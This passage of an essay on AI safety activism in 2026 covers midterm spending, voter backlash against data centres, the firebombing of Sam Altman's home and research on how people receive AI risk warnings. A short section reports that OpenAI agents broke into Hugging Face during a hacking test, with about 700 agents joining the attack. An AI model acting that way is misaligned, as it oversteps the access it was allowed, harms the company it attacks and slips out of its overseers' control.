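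Bores lost the primary in June 2026 anyway. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Bores as buried by the technology industry's money, but on NDTV Profit's figures Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The result alone doesn't show whether he would have lost without the attack, or done better without so much outside help.

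The effect on donors is clearer. Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million, and he dropped plans to give as much again after OpenAI's employees protested. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not donate again. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving to oppose the industry because he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising and feared its money would silence politicians. His stated reason is more direct evidence that the spending backfired than an election result would be.

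Safety donors could provoke the other side in the same way. By October, Trump's allies were attacking Anthropic and safety advocates with links to effective altruism, though they may have had reasons other than the donations.

### What the groups won in November

Super PACs that favour stricter AI rules outspent those aligned with the industry in the November election, in which Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) estimates from federal filings up to 6 November that the groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's spent $27.9 million. NDTV Profit gives higher figures of more than $63 million for Public First, which favours stricter rules, by its own count, and at least $54 million for the industry-aligned Leading the Future. However, the industry's donors also gave elsewhere. Andreessen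 and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the cycle, mostly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues.

| Group | Who is behind it | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, many in safe seats, but it lost all three competitive general-election races it chose |
| Public First | Dario Amodei and other AI safety donors | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
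| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed in the general election lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaigners | All six candidates it opposed lost |

A group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went undefeated in races like these, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Even those losses don't show that the money did harm. In South Carolina, a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent up to $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. But the money arrived in the last weeks, when her seat already looked in danger, so it may have been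 a response to her troubles rather than their cause. The Straits Times' *US midterms* suggests that the money motivated the opposition in some races, which is plausible but equally hard to prove.

The perfect records of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are also less impressive than they look. Gage credits them with eleven defeats out of eleven, but both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so they had only ten different targets. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. A swing to the Democrats can't easily explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but that was only one race.

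Public First's own results are a better comparison, because it supported candidates from both parties for the same cause. Its Democrats won, while its Republicans mostly lost. The winners included Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, each the architect of a major state AI law. If support for AI safety had decided these races, the group's Republicans would probably have done better. The districts differed in other ways, but party seems to have mattered more than AI policy. Public First set out to build support in both parties, but the election left it with many more Democratic allies than Republican ones.

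### What voters were voting about

Voters sided against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though other trackers give different totals. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major one. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76% in the same poll would oppose a new data centre in their community.

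A voter can call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change her vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but still voted mainly for Republicans. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. But the poll was released by Climate Power, an advocacy group whose president had already called the issue a huge opportunity for candidates.

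*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) gives the best breakdown by party. In the August survey of 1,000 adults that its writers conducted, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Among opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

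That link could run in either direction. Some people may have chosen the Democrat because they disliked data centres. Others may have preferred the Democrat first and then picked up her view of data centres, as the theory of cues predicts. A single survey can't separate these two explanations, because it asks each person about both things at the same time.

The respondents also explained their views in their own words. The environment came up most, in 28% of answers, followed by quality of life in 15%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% mentioned utility costs. Most of these answers are about water, noise and bills, though someone who wants AI "proven safe" before companies deploy it may share some of the campaigners' fears.

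Electricity prices are a rival explanation. Birnbaum and Allison report in *Data centres to deepfakes* that voters increasingly blamed AI for electricity bills that had risen by as much as 267%. A household that can't pay its bill may vote against the governing party without having heard any warning about superintelligence. Voters had other grievances too. CBS News (2026) found that most thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was wrong. In a poll of about 80,000 voters, summarised in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), roughly four in ten said they had used their vote for Congress to oppose Trump. A president's party also usually loses seats in midterms.

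Opposition to data centres may still reflect a wider fear of AI. CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centres near them, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. Catastrophe also came up during the campaign. Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his bid. The Georgia senator Jon Ossoff, who won easily, used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires who warn that AI could cause extinction while building bunkers for themselves. He presented extinction as a complaint about rich men, which is easier to campaign on than a treaty.

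### The Hugging Face break-in

AI systems also did alarming things in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Campaigners had warned for years that AI might escape human control, and now they had a real example. If concern rose afterwards, the break-in may be the reason, and the campaigners might have gained support even if they had spent nothing.

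The break-in can't explain the whole backlash, because opposition to data centres was already strong. It rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer, according to PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Most people in Engagious' focus groups learned of the break-in only from the script, so the outreach may have added to the incident's effect by telling people about it, while OpenAI gave them a reason to believe the news.

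### Whether Leicht was wrong

People who think campaigning worked can point to how politicians now behave. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he still came out in favour of state AI regulation. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development but later announced a halt to new data centre permits. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue much more than they fear the industry's money, according to NDTV Profit. The charge that donors manufactured the concern also did little visible damage, since the Democrats Public First supported won even though reporters had described their backers for months.

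Leicht could answer that he warned about a different outcome, a popular backlash that politicians satisfy with laws that don't make AI safer. A town's ban on data centres, for example, doesn't require anyone to test a model, though it could slow AI down if enough places copied it. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. But analysts told Reuters that projects might move to other states. Much of the anger was local and would have existed without AI safety donors, so the election is a poor test of what happens when funders deliberately build a movement.

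The evidence that partisanship has begun is stronger among politicians than among voters. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, call the backlash against technology companies "blue", the Democrats' colour. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of most Americans on AI and that Democrats should step in boldly. Her advice may be good for Democrats, but it gives Republican voters a reason to see regulation as a Democratic project. Trump, whose cues influence those voters most, kept defending data centres and said people who wanted to live in "squalor" should go without them.

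The Texas results may also discourage Republican politicians from supporting AI bills. Abbott and the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, who was running for the Senate, both changed their positions on data centres and still lost. They probably lost for many reasons, and Hinojosa accused Abbott of pausing permits in name only. The 24-point gap between Democratic and Republican voters on data centres is large, but nobody can say how much of it the campaign created without results for the same question from 2025. About half of Republicans are still on the same side as most Democrats.

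### What later surveys could show

A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, could separate voters who followed their party on AI from voters who chose a party because of AI. Researchers could use two equations:

*Worry about AI in 2028 = a + b × worry in 2026 + c × party in 2026*

*Democratic vote in 2028 = d + e × party in 2026 + f × worry in 2026*

"Party" is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. If c is positive, Democrats have become more worried than Republicans who were equally worried two years earlier, as we would expect if voters are following cues. If f is positive, people who were more worried in 2026 became more likely to vote for a Democrat than others in their own party, so the issue may have changed votes. Both could be positive. Researchers would also need to record changes in each household's electricity bill, because rising bills could increase both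 worry about AI and votes for Democrats.

Poll questions should cover data centres, safety tests and extinction separately. Republicans might keep opposing local data centres while turning against federal safety tests, and a single question about "AI regulation" would miss that. A good time to watch for this is the months after January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees and start questioning technology executives. If Republican support for safety tests falls while Democratic support rises, the campaign's new Democratic allies are probably driving Republicans away. If support holds in both parties, the election has done less damage than the speeches suggest.

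A party split over AI risk may appear among senators before it appears among the public. In 2025, when the issue wasn't identified with either party, all but one senator voted against the moratorium on state AI laws. If the proposal comes back, researchers can count how many Republicans still vote against it.

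## Whether alarm feeds violence and discredits moderates

Violence by one person could reduce support for AI safety campaigners in both parties. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It started a fire on top of a gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters that morning. He had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, an online forum that anyone can join, and within days people were arguing about whether campaigners shared the blame.

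### The case against the accused

The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, and that he later threatened to burn down OpenAI's offices with people inside. It says police found him with a document that called for the killing of AI executives. He faces two federal charges: attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. California has brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, and a judge ordered him held until trial.

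His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he had sought treatment for psychosis before the attack and was acutely psychotic during it. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

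It is also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, though the call is weak evidence of that.

### What PauseAI and Stop AI knew

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that Moreno-Gama joined its server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI says he held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. It banned him after the attack. A moderator then started deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

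Stop AI is a separate group that uses civil disobedience against AI companies. It says Moreno-Gama joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. This happened several months before the attack, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he also talked about violence against technology executives in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. Activists and journalists had each seen a possible warning sign, but nobody is known to have connected them.

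Both groups condemned the attack. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) also condemned it, on the day it happened. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is PauseAI's largest single funder, so its reputation was at risk too. The groups had good reason to play down their links with the accused, and much of what is publicly known about those links comes from them. But nobody has produced evidence that either group encouraged him.

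### How a warning might seem to justify violence

Critics fear that the warnings will convince some listeners that violence is justified. Someone who believes that AI is about to kill everyone, that a few well-known people are building it and that governments won't stop them may see an attack on those people as self-defence. Listeners can reach this conclusion even if the speaker never mentions violence and would be appalled by it.

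Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if it contains no call to violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers", a dismissive word for people who expect an AI catastrophe, should look at what they had "helped incite". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said more mildly that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such thoughts into the world has consequences.

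Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems act on human values), publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together and to suggesting that they shouldn't voice their concerns. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe said Lehane had accepted that there were legitimate reasons to question AI, so the two agreed more than their first exchange suggested.

Campaigners answer that violence wouldn't reduce the risk. If OpenAI's chief executive were killed, the company would replace him, and its rivals in the US and abroad would carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop every developer, which no private attacker can do. An attack also gives officials a reason to treat campaigners as a security threat. The US attorney in charge of the case said he would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change policy by force.

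*You can't trust violence* adds that people worried about extinction have solidly opposed private violence for years. Yudkowsky did call in *TIME* for states to enforce limits on AI by force, but governments enforce every law that way. *You can't trust violence* also criticizes people who taunt campaigners by saying that if they really believed AI could kill everyone, they would be bombing AI companies. People who say this to embarrass campaigners also tell frightened readers that violence follows from their beliefs.

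These replies show that the reasoning is bad, but critics worry that some people may act on it anyway. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, partly agrees with them. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blaming the AI safety community would be inappropriate, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. He wants continuous efforts to prevent radicalisation.

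### Warnings from companies and anger about data centres

AI executives, as well as campaigners, have used apocalyptic language, so someone who had never heard of PauseAI could have learned from Altman that AI might end in disaster. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) quotes Altman telling a Senate committee that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and Musk calling AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified, though he asked everyone to calm their rhetoric and tactics, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

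Company leaders may contribute to violence in a way that campaigners don't, because they also say AI is coming whatever anyone thinks of it. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) also blames executives who alternate between predicting extinction and predicting mass unemployment while asking for hundreds of billions of dollars. If alarming language does contribute to violence, companies and campaigners could both be responsible.

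Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had backed a data centre in his district. Neither Gibson nor his eight-year-old son, who was at home, was hurt. Gibson found a note opposing data centres. The police didn't announce a motive, so the link to data centres rests on the note, and the shooting had no apparent connection with fears of extinction. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton, which tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres in the previous year.

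If the note is genuine, an angry dispute over local development may be enough to cause violence, so campaigners who switch from talking about extinction to talking about electricity bills won't necessarily avoid it. A coalition also brings in people whose anger the organisers understand less well.

### What extremism researchers say

Abrams argues that people who think the end is near become more willing to take risks, and so more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She compares AI doom with the apocalyptic beliefs of Islamic State and of white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. People in such movements treat ordinary moral rules as suspended because the end is approaching. Her example closest to AI is the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence. Abrams notes that the leader wasn't representative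 of the rationalist community she came from.

The comparison with Islamic State leaves out that its leaders told followers to kill, while PauseAI and Stop AI tell members that violence will get them thrown out. A belief in catastrophe may make orders to kill more persuasive but have little effect by itself. Many religious people expect the end of the world and live peacefully, and Abrams herself cites a poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times.

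Abrams wrote again in November for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). She separates extremists whose only aim is to destroy a technology or industrial society from those who combine hostility to technology with another cause. The second kind matters to campaigners because an existing extremist group could recruit people frightened of AI, even if no AI group ever turned violent.

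The article cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This doesn't show that fear causes the support, since someone who distrusts every institution may both fear technology and approve of violence. Most people who say in a survey that violence can be justified will also never hurt anyone.

Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against confusing groups that want to destroy technology by force with those that want rules or a pause. He thinks officials should engage with AI's opponents. He says the Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines. If he is right, telling campaigners to be quiet could make violence more likely.

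Abrams wants industry leaders to stay open about risks but to avoid "doomerism". That advice is easier to follow for people who think extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at one in four can't make that sound mild without misleading people. But they can give the estimate without claiming certainty, treating particular executives as murderers, or telling listeners that nothing lawful will work. Each of these makes it easier for someone to conclude that only violence is left.

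### Why one attack cannot establish a rate

To find out how much violence the warnings cause, researchers would need this comparison:

*Attacks caused by warnings = number of listeners × (attack rate with the warnings − attack rate without them)*

Nobody knows any of the three numbers on the right. Suppose ten million people hear the warnings in a year and one of them attacks someone. If such attacks occur independently, the usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number of attacks that year runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. The true rate could be as low as 1 in 400 million listeners or as high as 1 in 1.8 million.

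Even if we knew the exact rate, we wouldn't know how many attacks the warnings caused. A violent or severely ill person might have attacked someone else, for another reason, if he had never heard of AI risk. But the warnings could still influence someone who is ill, since people in psychosis often take the content of their delusions from ideas around them. A court may decide what Moreno-Gama did and intended, but it can't establish what he would have done without the warnings.

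Fear of extinction is also a poor way to identify dangerous people. Most people in the national poll that Kestin and Soares cited thought reducing that risk should be a global priority, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Critics who cite one attack as proof of a pattern claim too much, but so do campaigners who conclude from millions of peaceful listeners that the risk is zero. In the net-effect sum, the share of listeners who turn violent is tiny, but each has an enormous weight. Ordinary message tests can't measure this risk, because a trial with 10,000 people would almost certainly include no future attacker.

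Researchers could learn more by counting threats than attacks, because threats are more common. If threats against AI companies rose after major campaigns where the campaigns ran, but not elsewhere, critics would have better evidence than a single criminal case.

### Whether extremists help or hurt moderates

Leicht expected respectable experts to suffer for activists' conduct. But the Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible, and that the movement against AI was gaining visibility and leverage even as people condemned its fringe. Research on radical flanks gives some support to both views.

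*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in all. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the second group was. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The description of the moderates never changed, but they seemed less radical beside a group that used radical tactics, so participants identified with them more.

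A study of real protests had a similar result. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil repeatedly disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. But everyone in Britain could see the news, so the study had no control group, and something else that fortnight may have caused part of the rise.

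Extreme protest is much worse for the group that does it. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the movement's central cause less. They saw the extreme acts as immoral and identified less with the protesters.

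These findings are compatible. Moderates can gain from the contrast when people see two separate groups, but when people see a single movement, the worst conduct reduces support for everyone in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an attack support for a moderate group rises by 2 points among people who see it as separate from the attacker and falls by 6 points among people who don't. The group then gains overall only if more than three-quarters of the public see it as separate.

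AI safety groups may not meet that condition. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. After the attack, some commentators called the accused a PauseAI activist. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, was on her way to a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about him. She expects the public to learn the difference as it becomes more familiar with the subject. The public had decades to get to know Friends of the Earth before Just Stop Oil appeared.

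None of these studies tested anything like attempted murder, which is far more extreme than blocking a road. Voters still turned against data centres in November, so the attack didn't visibly end the wider backlash against AI, but the vote doesn't show what they thought of PauseAI. It would be reckless to count on violence to help, and anyone who welcomed an attack for that reason would make it harder for the public to distinguish moderates from attackers.

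### What groups can notice and do

A group can see what its members write and how they behave at meetings, but not what a stranger on its server plans at home. In November 2025, Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, allegedly assaulted another leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told its staff to stay inside. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces a public statement in which activists who knew him said they had alerted security teams at the major AI companies. They could raise the alarm because they had worked with him, whereas PauseAI had only 34 messages from Moreno-Gama over two years.

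Groups can set rules in advance. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's future founders because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI later removed both of them too. Expulsions help outsiders tell the groups apart, but they can also leave the expelled person with angrier friends or none, and nobody to urge restraint. A group that excludes someone over talk of violence should decide who will stay in touch with that person and whom to warn if they make a threat.

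Stop AI's exchange with Moreno-Gama shows the limits of relying on a rule alone. The answer he got was correct and kept talk of violence off the forum, but he left and the group lost track of him. A moderator could have given the same answer and then asked him privately why he wanted to know, though nobody can say whether that would have changed anything.

Worrying posts need to reach someone whose job is to handle them. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, which covers its events and online spaces, gives an address where anyone can report a breach to a Designated Safeguarding Contact. That person can connect a strange question in one channel with an outburst in another, save messages before moderators delete them, and share information with other groups.

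Most reports will concern harmless people. If one member of a 100,000-member forum is planning an attack, and the moderators' test catches him but wrongly flags 1% of the others, they will have about 1,000 false alarms. Calling the police about everyone flagged would be cruel, and would teach frightened members to keep quiet. For an ambiguous post, a private conversation is a better first step. A direct threat, or signs that someone is preparing to carry one out, should be reported to the police and the intended target at once.

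Distressed members also need something useful and lawful to do. PauseAI offers protests, petitions and meetings with politicians, and argues that without organised groups, desperate people would be isolated, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people an alternative to violence. The idea is sensible but untested, and the case of Moreno-Gama is little evidence either way. His lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, but PauseAI says he never joined any of its campaigns.

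Campaigning can't treat psychosis, so organisers should know how to reach a crisis line or a member's family. They can also avoid making matters worse by not repeatedly exposing their most frightened volunteers to forecasts. Work with other people, such as preparing for a meeting with a local representative, is probably better than posting alone at night, because the others may notice when someone stops turning up.

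## What people who disagree have said, and how to sort their objections

Most people who reject a warning about AI never post anything, so moderators don't see their objections, and campaigners who want to know them have to ask. Several researchers have asked since 2022. Some of the objections they heard are about wording, but others, if correct, mean the campaign itself is mistaken.

### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

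In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up with 1,101 new participants, who said online whether they agreed and why. The researchers then labeled the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a comment could have several themes.

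| Theme | Share of objectors who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many of those who named other priorities were objecting to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone who says this may still want strict rules for AI and shouldn't be counted as an opponent of AI safety. Others named causes that the statement didn't mention, especially climate change. Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to name other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%). The sample was small and the researchers hadn't predicted the difference, but Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey in which only about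 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

People who said "not yet" often objected only that AI couldn't cause extinction at the time. One pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. They might answer differently now. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in a new poll saw a moderate risk. But the poll asked a different question, so it can't show how many people changed their minds.

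Rethink Priorities also warns that the reasons people give for objecting may not be what led them to object. If a campaigner answers the stated objection, the person may find another.

### Conversations with AI researchers before ChatGPT

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on 100 to 200 conversations, most of them with doctoral students. Hobbhahn, a doctoral student himself at the time, counted talks and poster sessions as well as long discussions. He had no fixed questions and kept no tally of answers, so his lessons are one person's impressions.

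People took Hobbhahn less seriously when he began with extinction than when he began with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network. Many assumed AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Most thought deliberate misuse, such as government surveillance, was a much bigger problem than unintended harm.

Professors and postdoctoral researchers were the quickest to dismiss Hobbhahn. He suggests this was because their standing depended on their existing work, they outranked him, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. He had spoken to only a handful of professors, but *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports a similar pattern in a larger survey from the summer of 2022, in which researchers with five years' experience or less thought the risks were greater than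 more senior researchers did.

Even academics who agreed with Hobbhahn rarely changed what they worked on. He stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worried about AI risk, then suggested safety work close to what his listeners already did. One reader objected that academics would go on misunderstanding AI safety if nobody mentioned extinction to them. Hobbhahn replied that he advised only against starting with extinction, and that it came up in many of his conversations after half an hour.

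In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences, and presented two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were divided on both. Those who disagreed said that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that tests would catch it, or that nobody would give a system such a badly chosen objective. Seventeen were more concerned about misuse, and eleven thought humanity faced worse dangers than AI.

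Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures suggest that a long private conversation can matter, but nobody surveyed a similar group of researchers who hadn't had one.

### The texts researchers liked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety by how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. The favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by the AI researcher Sam Bowman. The participants tended to dislike essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which were popular among effective altruists. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence,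 and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

Several readers of the study doubted that campaigners should choose texts this way. One pointed out that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment, so researchers may have liked them because there was little to dispute. Others feared that choosing arguments for their appeal would recruit people convinced by bad arguments, who would then do poor safety research. One reader defended starting with uncontroversial points, as long as they are true, because people can then work out the implications for themselves.

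The ratings can't settle this argument, because the study didn't measure whether any text changed anyone's mind. They also don't show whether participants were responding to Steinhardt's reasoning or to his reputation. One reader suggested testing this by putting a famous researcher's name on one of the unpopular essays.

### Unfamiliarity and low concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The survey asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew it only by name. The abstract says that only 21% had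 heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

The experts who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But the link is weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared).

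Even this weak link may not mean that learning about AI safety makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about it. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who knew the ideas and took the danger seriously, and they could account for part of the correlation. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A few pages can't replace a whole literature, but they would probably have changed opinions more if ignorance were the main obstacle.

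The survey also shows that experts can be both concerned and sceptical. Among those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least roughly a fifth must have agreed with both.

### What safety researchers regret

Supporters can also be good critics of a campaign, because they have seen mistakes that never became public. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean (2024) asked 17 people who work on AI safety what big mistakes the movement had made. Nine complained about abstract arguments with too little evidence, eight about insularity and six about poor communication. Five thought it was probably bad that the movement had helped create the leading AI companies. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation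 FAR.AI, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

The interviewees often contradicted one another. Four thought that some voices in the movement were too extreme or strange, but the AI professor David Krueger thought people were too scared to say plainly that AI might take over. Three opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it. The other 13 may also have had views on a pause, since McLean counted only the people who brought a subject up.

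All 17 interviewees already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could be an existential risk, so we can learn little from the interviews about why other people reject the idea. McLean also approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom many interviewees criticised, but none was available to give their side.

### How researchers' attitudes have changed

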